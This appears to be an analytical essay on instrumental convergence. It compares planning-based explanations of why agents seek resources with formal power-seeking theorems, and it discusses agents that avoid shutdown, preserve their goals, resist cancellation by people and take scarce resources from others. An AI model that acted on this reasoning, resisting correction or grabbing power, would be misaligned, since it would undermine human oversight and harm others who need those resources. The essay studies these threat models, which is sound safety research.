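| Today only | 10 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| All ten days by today's goal, overlooking that a switch changes what it will do | 100 | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| All ten days by today's goal, foreseeing what it will do | 100 | 10 | 10 | Keep |
| Each day by the goal it has that day | 100 | 100 | 190 | Switch to the easy goal |

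Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved general results about the last three rows. An "ignorant" agent, which overlooks how changing itself will affect its later behavior, may change its goal or keep it. A "hedonistic" agent, which judges the future by its future goals, will adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. An agent resists a change of goal if it foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goal. Even then, it has no reason to keep a part of its goal that makes no difference to its later actions. A comment in the discussion describes an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. The agent loses nothing by dropping the condition about killing if killing would never help it make more paperclips.

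Petr suspected that Southan and colleagues had in mind an agent that looks only at the present, as in the first row. Southan replied that the argument is about what rationality requires, whatever the agent's utility function, and does not predict what any agent will do. Seth Herd objected that an agent that doesn't care whether it achieves its goal hardly has a goal in the ordinary sense. Southan agreed that anyone who wants to challenge the argument should look at what it means to have a goal.

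Another participant argued that people are likely to build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a thesis that would hold even for a superintelligence completely unlike present systems. Goal preservation may therefore be common, but unlike the need for money, it depends on how an agent evaluates its own future. An agent that hires a hall has to pay for it whichever of the four standards in the table it uses.

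### Cognitive enhancement and better technology

Cognitive enhancement improves the planner's search without changing the facts, the actions, the starting state or the goal, so the set of possible plans stays the same. A better planner finds one of these plans sooner, or finds a more efficient one, but the planner's speed is not a precondition for any of the actions involved in staging a concert.

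Some information is a precondition in the ordinary sense. Opening a safe requires knowing the combination, and looking it up is an action that adds this fact. But information often only helps an agent choose between actions. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 dollars if it arrives today, and one of two roads is closed, with equal probability. A driver who guesses earns 50 dollars on average, and a driver who asks first earns 100, so the answer is worth 50 dollars. Bostrom describes this way of valuing information, and notes that information has no value if it will never affect a decision. Asking is worthwhile, but it is not a precondition, because a driver who guesses correctly can deliver the package without asking.

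Better technology usually adds new actions. The printing press made it possible to print a newspaper, and no fact in a model from before the invention represents that change. New actions can remove landmarks, so a planner with new technology may no longer need things it used to need. A modeller could include the action in advance with the precondition "press exists", which would make inventing the press a possible subgoal, but only if the modeller can already describe what the technology will do. Once people can buy presses, a press is a resource like any other.

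### Better planning as the common subgoal

Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo propose an explanation that also covers the planner. In *P₂B*, a recursive abbreviation of "Plan to P₂B Better", they argue that all the usual convergent subgoals are ways to bring about more or better planning toward one's goal. An agent that cannot reach its goal by an obvious sequence of actions has to leave the rest to a successor, typically its own future self, so it benefits from anything that puts that successor in a better position. Cognitive enhancement makes the successor a better planner, and resources give it better options. Self-preservation ensures that there is a successor, and goal preservation keeps it working toward the same goal. Data helps too, as when someone looks up from a phone so that their immediate future self can find the door.

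Kumar and Kokotajlo have to define planning very broadly to cover so much. Their definition includes carrying out a plan and following rules of thumb that lead to similar behavior. They accept that this may make their claim true by definition, but defend the claim as a useful way to think about agency. One commenter objected that we could just as easily say that planning serves resource acquisition, since better planning lets an agent use resources it couldn't use before. Kumar and Kokotajlo might answer that an agent reaches its goal by executing plans, but the same is true of using resources.

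Another commenter brought up an optimal policy stored as a lookup table, which lists the best action for every situation. The table has no planning to improve, yet its actions may include staying alive and gaining power. Someone replied that anything that acts like a planner counts as one under the broad definition, so when the table's actions help with its goal, they improve its planning. But if every helpful action counts as an improvement in planning, no example could show that the proposal is wrong.

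Shared preconditions explain the lookup table without a broad definition of planning. If staging a concert requires a hall and the hall costs money, the best action for a promoter with no money may be to raise some, whether a planner works this out or a table lists it. Shared preconditions also suggest that neither side of the dispute about resources is right in general. Even a good planner needs money to hire the hall, and a promoter with plenty of money may still need a plan. Preconditions mostly don't account for cognitive enhancement, which better planning explains more naturally.

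| Convergent subgoal | Is it a precondition? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Fits | Covers what the plan's steps require |
| Access | Fits | Can be a subgoal only if some action grants it |
| Continued operation | Fits with an added fact | The model needs "executor running" and an action that can delete it |
| Goal preservation | Fits with an added fact | The model must include the executor's goal, and later steps must depend on it |
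| Better technology | Does not fit | Equipment for an action already in the model counts as a resource |
| Cognitive enhancement | Does not fit | Information that an action requires is an exception |

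## When a plan needs enough and when it needs more

Of the items on Bostrom's list, resources and access fit the planning definitions best, but a plan needs only the amount its steps require. A precondition either holds or it doesn't, and once it holds, the planner has no reason to work on it further. The shared-precondition explanation therefore predicts that agents with different goals will seek money and that each will stop when it has enough. Fears about AI systems mostly concern agents that don't stop. As Thorstad points out, the claim that agents pursue power leaves open how much of it they will pursue, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on the amount.

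### The stopping point in STRIPS

Suppose that hiring a hall requires "budget available" and that fundraising adds this fact. A state is a set, so adding a fact that it already contains changes nothing: if *f* ∈ *s*, then *s* ∪ {*f*} = *s*. A second fundraiser in a row would therefore have no effect. A backward planner never proposes a second, because choosing the first removes "budget available" from the description, and another would add nothing that the description still contains. A sequence with ten fundraisers still counts as a plan, because the definition allows wasted steps, but nothing in the problem favors it. The promoter has to raise money again only if paying for the hall deletes "budget available" and a later step, such as printing posters, needs it.

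STRIPS can represent amounts crudely, with a separate fact for each level. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes an input language for planners and gives an example in which a vehicle's tank is full, half full or empty, and each drive lowers it by one level. A car with a full tank has to get from Paris to Rome by way of Berlin, and a truck with half a tank has to get from Rome to Paris. The car makes two drives and the truck makes one, so both arrive empty. The goal specifies only where the vehicles end up, so arriving empty satisfies it as well as arriving with full tanks would.

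### From facts to amounts

In numeric planning, a state also contains numbers. An action can have a precondition such as "fuel is at least 40" and an effect that subtracts 40. In Fox and Long's numeric version of the example, the drive from Paris to Berlin takes 40 units of fuel and the drive from Berlin to Rome takes 30. Working backwards, the car needs at least 30 units in Berlin and so at least 70 in Paris. In general, a planner that needs *k* units after an action that uses *c* units needs *k* + *c* before it. The planner has no fuel subgoal if the car starts with 100 units, but it has to get another 20 if the car starts with 50.

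"Fuel is at least 70" is a fact, since it is either true or false in any given state. A plan with numeric conditions therefore still has a point at which it has enough, though the numbers can change where that point is. Hoffmann (2011), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, calls a problem *monotonic* if higher values never make a condition fail or an effect come out lower. In a monotonic problem, any plan that works with 70 units of fuel also works with 700, but the extra 630 units are not necessarily useful.

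How much of a resource a plan needs depends on whether its actions use the resource up. *PDDL 2.1* (2011), a comment on the planning language of that name, distinguishes consumable resources from renewable ones, which are free again after use. A plan needs enough of a consumable resource to cover its total use, but only as much of a renewable one as it uses at any one time. Five deliveries in a row, for example, take fuel for five trips but only one truck.

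### Steps that use up what they need

Long plans can need a lot of a consumable resource. *A Hybrid LP–RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2014) uses a competition problem called Settlers, in which a planner builds up industry and transport from raw materials. A ship takes 4 units of iron. Each unit of iron takes 1 unit of ore and 2 of coal, and each unit of coal takes 1 of timber, so one ship takes 4 units of ore and 8 of timber, not counting the materials for the mine and other buildings.

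If *n*ₐ is the number of times that a plan uses action *a*, and δₐ is the amount that *a* adds to a resource (negative if *a* consumes it), then

final stock = starting stock + Σ *n*ₐ · δₐ.

The final stock can't fall below zero, which gives a minimum for the starting stock. The true requirement may be higher, because the equation doesn't account for the order of the actions, and a plan may have to use some of the stock before adding to it.

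Such requirements are easy to underestimate. Many planners estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring delete effects, as the fast landmark test does. Coles and colleagues point out that if a settlement has 2 units of each resource and doesn't need a ship, such an estimate never includes producing more, however much there is to build. It can even count loading a unit of timber onto a cart and unloading it again as a way to get a second unit. A written argument that lists "money" once among the things a plan needs has a similar defect, because it doesn't record how many payments the plan requires.

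The extra assumption here is that the goal takes many steps and each step uses up some resource. This can make the requirement enormous, but it is still a definite amount. Even an agent with endless work doesn't need an endless stock if it can get more along the way. *TALplanner in IPC-2002* (2011) contrasts airplanes that can refuel anywhere with a planetary rover that can recharge only in the sun. The airplanes' planner considers fuel only to use less of it, while the rover has to keep enough energy to reach its next sunny spot.

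### Uncertain costs

So far the planner has known how many units of a resource each step requires. Suppose instead that a step requires 10, 20 or 40 units, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and fails if the agent has too few. An agent with 10 units has a 50% chance of success. With 20 units the chance is 80%, and with 40 it is 100%, so having more than 40 doesn't help. The average requirement is 19 units, but an agent with exactly 19 has only a 50% chance of success.

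An agent may thus want 40 units for a step that will probably need 10, on the extra assumption that it values a higher chance of success enough to pay for it. Each of the first 10 units adds an average of 5 percentage points to the chance of success, each of the next 10 adds 3, and each of the last 20 adds only 1. If units cost a dollar each and leftovers are worthless, going from 20 units to 40 is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 100 dollars. An agent that values success at 60 dollars should hold 20 units and accept a one-in-five chance of failure.

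NASA researchers faced this choice with Mars rovers, whose use of time and power depends on slopes, soil and temperature. Bresina, Dearden and colleagues (2013), in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, cite an estimate that the 1997 Pathfinder rover was idle between 40% and 75% of the time because plans had failed. One remedy is to assume that a drive will take one or two standard deviations more time and power than average. In the example above, one standard deviation is about 11 units, so this rule means holding about 30 or 42 units. Holding 30 is no better than holding 20, and the step can never use about 2 of the 42.

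Such caution can lower a plan's average score, because the rover can't do science with the time and power it keeps in reserve. In one of their examples, the cautious plan replaces a set of spectral images with a single high-resolution photograph. It earns 10 points whatever happens, while the bolder plan earns 32 on average, with a worst case of 0 and a best case of 100.

There is a stopping point at 40 units because the step can't require more than that. Suppose it instead required 10 units with probability 1/2, 20 with probability 1/4, 30 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Every further 10 units would then halve the chance of failure, but no amount would eliminate it. An agent that lost nothing by getting more units would always have a reason to get more. Bostrom's paperclip maker is in a similar position, since each recount of its 32 paperclips reduces its doubt without removing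 it.

### Tasks that have not arrived

An agent may also want resources for work that nobody has given it yet. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) considers a household robot that receives one task at a time. There are usually several states in which it could leave the house when it finishes. Starting from *s*₀, it looks for a final state *s* that completes the current task and minimizes

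cost(*s*₀, *s*) + Σ *P*(*τ*) · cost(*s*, *τ*),

where *P*(*τ*) is the probability that the next task is *τ*. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies the idea to a robot with no current task. The first term then disappears, and the robot in effect looks for a centroid, like the forest ranger choosing a campsite.

The extra assumption is that the agent includes what future tasks will require in what it needs now. Suppose the agent with the uncertain step expects to take a second such step and can't get more units in between. With 40 units, which guaranteed one step, it has only a 64% chance of completing both. With 60 units the chance is 96%, and with 80 it is certain to complete both. Each further task the agent counts adds 40 units to the amount that guarantees success. The household robot counts only one future task, so its preparations have a limit. An agent that counted every task it might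 ever receive and expected no new supplies might never have enough.

### Goals that reward quantity

The stopping point also disappears if the goal changes from completing the step once to completing it as many times as possible. Suppose the agent repeats the step until it can't pay for the next one. If *p*(*c*) is the probability that a step costs *c* units, the expected number of completed steps with *h* units is

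*m*(*h*) = Σ *p*(*c*) · (1 + *m*(*h* − *c*)),

where the sum covers the costs that the agent can afford and *m*(0) = 0. For example, *m*(10) = 0.5 and *m*(20) = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.05.

| Units held | Chance of completing one step | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80% | 1.05 |
| 40 | 100% | 2.05 |
| 80 | 100% | 4.15 |
| 160 | 100% | 8.36 |

The middle column stops rising at 40 units. The right-hand column keeps rising because another 10 units can't reduce the number of steps completed, and there is always some chance that they allow one more. In the long run, the agent completes about one step for every 19 units. If each step is worth more to the agent than 19 units cost, it should keep buying units as long as the price stays the same.

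The step has the same preconditions under both goals, so they can't have removed the limit. That takes the extra assumption that the final goal has no highest level of success. A deadline would restore the limit. If the agent has time for only five steps, 200 units cover the worst case, and anything beyond that is useless.

Planning researchers usually express such goals as a quantity that the plan should maximize. Fox and Long consider a planner that has to deliver the vehicles and maximize the fuel left in their tanks. It may add refueling stops that neither vehicle needs for its trip. If refueling is unlimited, there is no best plan, because one more stop improves any plan. They add that no general procedure can decide whether a problem has a best plan. Their goal rewards fuel directly, so fuel is part of the final goal and no longer just a means. The agent that wants as many steps as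 possible values only the steps, but it has just as little reason to stop.

Many goals lie between completing a single task and seeking an unlimited quantity of something. In *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014), Meuleau, Benazera and colleagues plan for a rover with a list of scientific targets, each of which earns its reward only once. The rover usually can't reach them all. A graph of the expected reward against the time and energy remaining has humps and plateaus. On a plateau, a little more energy adds almost no expected reward until the rover has enough to attempt another target. The rover saves energy only if that lets it achieve more goals, and once it has completed the list, it has no use for the energy left. Someone who saw it operate only on a small battery might wrongly conclude that it would always seek more energy.

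### Rivals for the same supply

STRIPS assumes that only the planned actions change the world, but a rival may take a resource that the planner leaves for later.

Suppose two agents each have to take one step that needs an uncertain number of units, as above, and both depend on a store of 60 units that nobody will refill. If each agent learns how much it needs before taking anything, and takes only that much, both succeed unless both steps need 40 units, which happens 4% of the time. In that case whoever comes second fails, so an agent with an even chance of coming first succeeds 98% of the time. If one agent instead takes 40 units before it knows how much it needs, and keeps whatever is left over, it is certain to succeed, but the other agent has only 20 units and an 80% chance. Taking the units early therefore raises the first agent's chance of success by 2 percentage points and lowers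 the other's by 18.

The first agent still takes no more than its step might require. To explain why it would take more, we need further assumptions about the rival. If the rival might steal up to 15 units from the agent's stock, the agent needs 55 to be safe. If the rival's success would ruin the agent's plan, the agent may want all 60 units just to keep the rival from getting them.

### Whether shared needs can favor leaving resources for others

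In January 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that subgoals can instead give agents a reason to leave resources alone. Someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the baker first has to get cocoa powder, and the oven melts or the eggs break during that errand, there will be no cake. So although the final goal puts no limits on what happens after the cake is baked, the subgoal of getting cocoa comes with implicit constraints against spoiling the other things the cake requires.

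This follows from the planning definitions. While a backward planner looks for a way to get cocoa, "oven works" and "eggs intact" are still in its description, so it rejects any action that would delete them. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* similarly requires planners that work on several subgoals separately to make sure that one plan doesn't undo another when they merge them. The constraint lasts only as long as some later step needs the fact.

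In Wentworth and Lorell's second case, a chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or ruin tools that later dishes might need. Other chefs are working too, so the chef should put leftover eggs where the others will look for them. Many dishes also need clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who wanted only this cake might take all of these at the start, but this chef has a reason to leave them available, and even to clean a counter for somebody else.

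Suppose the two steps that draw on the store of 60 units are both parts of one banquet, which fails if either step fails. If the agents take only what they need, the banquet succeeds 96% of the time. If one of them takes 40 units at the start and keeps what it doesn't use, the banquet succeeds only 80% of the time, so both agents have a reason to hold back. When each agent cares only about its own step, each has a reason to grab, even though the store is the same size and the steps need the same amounts. We can infer from the shared precondition that both agents will need the store, but we have to know their goals to tell whether they will share it.

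Wentworth and Lorell accept that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope to avoid this problem by generalizing. If only a few things are widely needed, an agent that avoided interfering with any of them would stay out of most people's way, whatever those people wanted. They suggest building an AI system with no final goal of the usual kind, whose highest goals would carry the same constraints as subgoals. This might make it *corrigible*, which roughly means that it would not get in the way of people's goals or their attempts to correct it. They present the idea as a research direction and suggest, among other things, training a system to solve problems with many copies of itself or with other systems.

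Such a system might well be safer, but its restraint would come from its design. The baker protects the eggs because the cake needs them. If the baker's plan doesn't need the taxi driver, it gives the baker no reason to protect the driver, and a designer who wants that protection has to build it in. Agents with different goals sometimes have a reason to spare each other. A promoter who has booked a hall for next month needs its owner to stay in business until the concert, but not afterward.

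Protecting only widely shared needs would also leave some people unprotected. In the earlier example of the survey, the clinic and the app, six of the nine methods need money and only one needs a licence. A system that protected money and ignored licences would not interfere with most plans, but it might ruin a clinic whose only workable method was the one that needs a licence. And with a resource that people use up, the system can't avoid interfering, because every unit it takes is one nobody else can have. Its designers would have to decide how much it may take and whose plans take priority when there isn't enough for everyone.

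## How the account compares with theorems about power-seeking

When a resource is scarce, an agent with no drive for it may still take it from others. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent must do this to follow its best strategy. Several mathematical results, including this one, derive convergence without assuming a drive, but they don't all explain it in the same way.

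### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or yield new ones. Each region's final state gets a separate score, and the agent's utility is the sum of these scores. If every state of a region has the same score, the agent is *indifferent* to that region.

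Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region and can extract resources there without permanently giving any up, using only what the rest of its strategy leaves free. Suppose also that these resources would let it get more utility from the other regions than it could without extracting anything from this one. Then every optimal strategy extracts something from the region. This still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the gap between the region's best and worst scores. If the resources may turn out to be useless, at least one optimal strategy still extracts them, but others may leave the region alone.

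Their example is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out. Burning a bit yields a unit of energy, flipping a bit uses one, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of three bits each, and the agent cares only about the first, where every bit is 0. If it uses that region alone, it has to burn one bit to flip another and ends up with a single 1, so *u* is 1. If it burns all three bits of the second region, it can flip all three in the first, which is worth 3. Every optimal strategy therefore burns the second region. Anyone living there would be safe only if the agent valued leaving the region intact at 2 or more.

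This is close to the explanation from shared preconditions. Flipping a bit has "energy available" as a precondition and deletes it, while burning a bit adds it. No strategy can produce more than one 1 without burning something in the second region. The theorem also assumes a goal that rewards quantity. Without that assumption, a STRIPS planner asked for a single 1 could burn one of the first region's own bits and leave the second region alone.

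The theorem covers one utility function at a time, so it doesn't show how many utility functions meet its conditions. That number depends on how many goals the extracted resources would help with, an empirical question that the planning account also depends on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious to find their theorems trivial, but the theorems add a precise list of what a critic has to deny. For example, some critics argue that powerful AI systems would leave people alone because space contains far more energy than Earth. Under the theorem, that abundance isn't enough, and the critic has to show that stripping Earth as well would use up more resources than it yielded.

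The model is also limited in that its agent in effect knows everything and always finds the best strategy. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so a modeller can represent its survival only by adding special states in which it loses all its useful actions. Planning has the same difficulty, since a planner can't adopt staying switched on as a subgoal until someone adds "executor running" to its model.

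### Keeping more outcomes within reach

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) derive convergence from the number of outcomes an agent can still reach. They work with *Markov decision processes*, each of which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy picks an action in every state. An optimal policy earns the most total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

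They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward an optimal policy earns from *s* onward, and E averages over many possible reward functions *R*. The formula subtracts the reward for being in *s* because the agent is already there. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can step from a state to any of *n* others and stay there, that state has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1), the average of the highest of *n* such rewards.

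Suppose a promoter owns a piano and a tent, has time for one event, and is offered a boat in exchange for both. If the promoter accepts, the only possible event is a boat party. If the promoter refuses, there is a later choice between a recital, which needs the piano, and a circus, which needs the tent. Accepting leads to a state with a power of 1/2, and refusing leads to one with a power of 2/3. Now suppose the three events are given rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in every possible order, ignoring any reward along the way.

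| Boat party | Recital | Circus | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Trade |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Trade |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep |

Keeping the piano and the tent is best in four of the six rows, or two thirds. The general proof relies on a pairing that these rows illustrate. If trading is best in a row, swapping the rewards of the boat party and the recital gives a row in which keeping is best. Each row in which trading is best has its own partner in which it isn't, so trading can't be best in more than half of the rows. Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds for any reward function whenever the futures open after one choice include a relabeled copy of those open after the other, provided the agent can't reach either set of futures another way.

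This reasoning also applies to shutdown. Modellers usually represent being switched off as a state the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to many other states where it could end up. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown under most permutations of any reward function. Similarly, most reward functions for the video game Pac-Man favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

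A choice that gives an agent more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a state that gives access to three final outcomes. Two of them can be reached from it only through a second state, which the agent could have entered directly. With random rewards as above, the first state has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But going to the first is optimal only a third of the time, because an agent that prefers either of the two outcomes reached through the second state has no reason to go through the first.

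The theorems concern *option value*, the value a state has because of how many different outcomes an agent can still reach from it. They do not require the agent's possible plans to share a precondition. A promoter who wants a recital refuses the trade to keep the piano, and would willingly give away the tent, while one who wants a circus refuses it to keep the tent. Both make the same choice, though their plans need different things. All three events take the promoter's time, but that does not explain the refusal, because the promoter has the time whether or not the trade goes ahead. The tent has no option value for a promoter who has settled on a recital. It has some for a promoter who has not decided, and counting outcomes also helps an observer predict what a promoter with unknown plans will do.

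### A shared precondition that adds no options

Conversely, having a resource can be a landmark for every goal without putting more goals within reach. Suppose a promoter has no money, all three events require the same deposit, and a friend will lend the deposit or take it back at any time. Having the money is then a landmark for all three goals, so a planner asked for any of the events would borrow it. But borrowing doesn't increase the number of events within reach, because the promoter could already reach all three by taking the loan.

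A result by Turner and colleagues covers this case. If an agent can move with certainty between two states, in either direction, in one step, the power of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the discount rate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, having the deposit therefore adds at most 0.01 to the promoter's power.

The theorems' symmetry argument still favors borrowing if doing nothing forever counts as a fourth outcome, because one of the three events then has the highest reward in three quarters of the permutations. But it would favor crossing a road just as much if the promoter had to do that instead of borrowing money, because the argument depends only on how many outcomes lie beyond the step. The planning account explains that borrowing comes before all three events because hiring a hall, a tent or a boat takes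 money.

The two explanations overlap when a means is hard to get or easy to lose permanently. If the friend will lend the deposit today and never again, a promoter who declines gives up all three events. Borrowing then both satisfies a shared precondition and preserves options. Many cases that worry AI safety researchers are of this kind, because a switched-off system usually can't turn itself back on.

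### How much convergence predicts

Both sets of theorems assume a good deal about the agent's situation or goals, such as regions that evolve separately or rewards that add up over time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) seeks a more general result. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it can have any utility function over the outcomes. A *random agent* draws its utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, does not rule out any utility function in advance, and assigns zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. Tarsney then asks which of two positions such an agent would choose, and defines three strengths of convergence.

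| Convergence | How a random agent chooses between two positions | A kind of power that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | It is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one | The higher position offers a relabeled copy of everything the lower one offers |
| Strict | It is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one | The higher position offers everything the lower one does and something more |
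| Absolute | It is certain to choose the higher-ranked one | The higher position improves on the lower one in every direction |

A position offers a set of *lotteries*, which are ways of distributing probability over the outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes. Without money, an agent can give any one of them a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. With money, it can give any one of them an 80% chance, leaving 10% for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects a value of 0.625 without money and 0.85 with it. Any agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes gains something, so the convergence is absolute. Such an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the money.

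No outcome in this example strictly requires money, so a search for landmarks would miss its value. Bostrom originally described a means as something that *increases the chances* of success, and Tarsney's definitions capture this better than preconditions do. But Tarsney acknowledges that assuming a resource helps with every end is an idealization, and that real choices nearly always involve giving something up.

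When they do, convergence may predict nothing. Suppose there are four outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome to a 50% chance and leaves each of the others with a one in six chance. An agent that is content with any of three outcomes and dreads the fourth scores 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest scores 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say which power a random agent would prefer. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no ranking of all possible positions is convergent, even in the weak sense.

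The planning account has a similar gap. In the example of the survey, the clinic and the app, whether more plans needed money or access depended on which tasks people requested most. Without knowing something about the goals, we can confidently rank two preconditions only if one is useful wherever the other is.

Tarsney concludes that convergence would predict the most about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they would lose a lot by trying or could already expect to do very well without it. Convergence would predict much less in a world of many competing agents, like the present human one, where nobody can get close to such power and seeking it rules out other things an agent may want. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's.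 For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

### Whether random desires favor any particular means

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an agent's desires at random but reaches a more skeptical conclusion. In the draft of that paper, Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, that assigns a degree of desirability to each complete way the world could go. These degrees all have the same average, vary symmetrically around it, and are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world provides no information about the others. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions in a single decision.

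With three or more actions, Sia can still be more likely to choose some than others. An action that might lead to many different worlds tends to have middling expected value, because good and bad worlds cancel out. An action with a certain result more often has a very high or very low value, so it is more likely to be the best option. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the most predictable of three actions 38% of the time and the least predictable 29% of the time. Besides the bias toward keeping one's desires, Gallow finds a bias toward actions that allow more choices later, but no general bias toward survival or resources. These biases mean only that Sia picks an action more often than one time in *n* when it has *n* to choose from.

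The promoter's example shows how the account fits with the theorems about options. The promoter has three complete plans: trade for the boat and hold a party, keep everything and give a recital, or keep everything and put on a circus. If each plan's value is an independent draw from the same distribution, each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. But two of the three plans begin by refusing the trade, so refusing is the right first step two thirds of the time. A commenter on Gallow's 2023 draft made the general point that instrumental convergence concerns how many of the best plans contain a certain step, which comparing plans in pairs doesn't reveal.

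Gallow accepts that an early step toward power benefits from appearing in more plans, but replied to the commenter that such plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. The commenter then proposed a case in which nothing is left to chance and the number of available actions stays the same. The state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent can change any one of them by 0.01 at each step, or by 0.1 if it first improves its technology. The commenter expects most random utility functions to favor improving the technology first.

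That expectation depends on the independence assumption. If every possible history has its own unrelated value, larger changes are no better than smaller ones, since both lead to equally many histories. Larger changes become useful when similar worlds have similar values, so that an agent wants to move in a particular direction. Two other commenters objected that the independence assumption is unrealistic because real desires work like this.

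The planning account makes the opposite assumption about goals. In STRIPS, a recital paid for with a loan satisfies the goal "recital held" just as well as one paid for with savings. Under Gallow's assumptions these are separate worlds, and Sia may love one and hate the other for no further reason. If goals were like that, the distinction between means and ends would lose most of its meaning, because everything along the way would be part of the end. But the objection applies to goals that concern how something gets done. If the goal includes "no loan taken out" and there is no other source of money, no plan can achieve it, and an agent that cares more about avoiding loans than about the recital won't hold the recital.

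Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful in the same way as free birthday candles, which nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will hoard. Tarsney answers that the results about power are elementary but still have consequences, such as an agent's willingness to run risks for a stronger position. The objection applies to one claim in the planning account, that a backward planner seeks the unmet preconditions of its steps, because this is true by construction. Whether different goals, such as putting on a concert and publishing a newspaper, share preconditions depends on facts about those activities, and it could have turned out that they don't.

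Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow without using a distribution over goals. If an agent regards its goal as settled and must work for some time to reach it, the chance that people will cancel the goal before then reduces how much of it the agent should expect to achieve, whatever the goal is. This has the same form as a precondition, because the later steps of a plan need the goal to still be in force. Clark makes exceptions for goals that depend on the welfare of the people who can cancel them, and for agents that see human correction as useful because they may be mistaken. Clark also concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it can't predict what an agent will do, since an agent may lose more by resisting than it gains. The planning account has the same weakness for conditions that the planned steps don't strictly need.

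The commenter who most firmly rejected convergence arguments raised a different objection, that any probability distribution over all possible goals is arbitrary except the one that training produces in practice. This objection applies to the planning account whenever it averages over tasks. But researchers can observe which tasks people give a planner, which they can't do for the frequency of a goal among all conceivable minds. And if a fact is a landmark for every goal on a list, that remains true however common each goal is.

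### What permuted rewards reveal about real agents

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the option theorems but denies that they support the fear of catastrophe. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown. That matters for whether people could stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why the system would try. Turner and colleagues call the step from keeping options open to seizing resources a conjecture, and they add that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

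The planning account explains why agents seek resources without such a conjecture, because the steps of a plan use resources. Like the theorems, it doesn't show that catastrophe would follow, since a plan needs only a certain amount of resources. Reaching that conclusion from either account requires further assumptions about what the agent wants and what it can do.

A more damaging objection concerns how the theorems count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. Designers could then apparently remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all so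 similar, then the number of states is a poor guide in the original case too, and it matters little that shutdown is only one state.

Dividing up the outcomes also changes the result for the promoter. If the boat comes in ten colors and the model treats a party on each color of boat as a separate outcome, there are 12 outcomes. Refusing the trade is then best in only 2 out of every 12 permutations instead of 2 out of every 3, though nothing about the piano, the tent or the boat has changed. Tarsney's strict convergence still holds when one position offers everything the other does and more, because dividing up the outcomes doesn't remove anything from the larger set.

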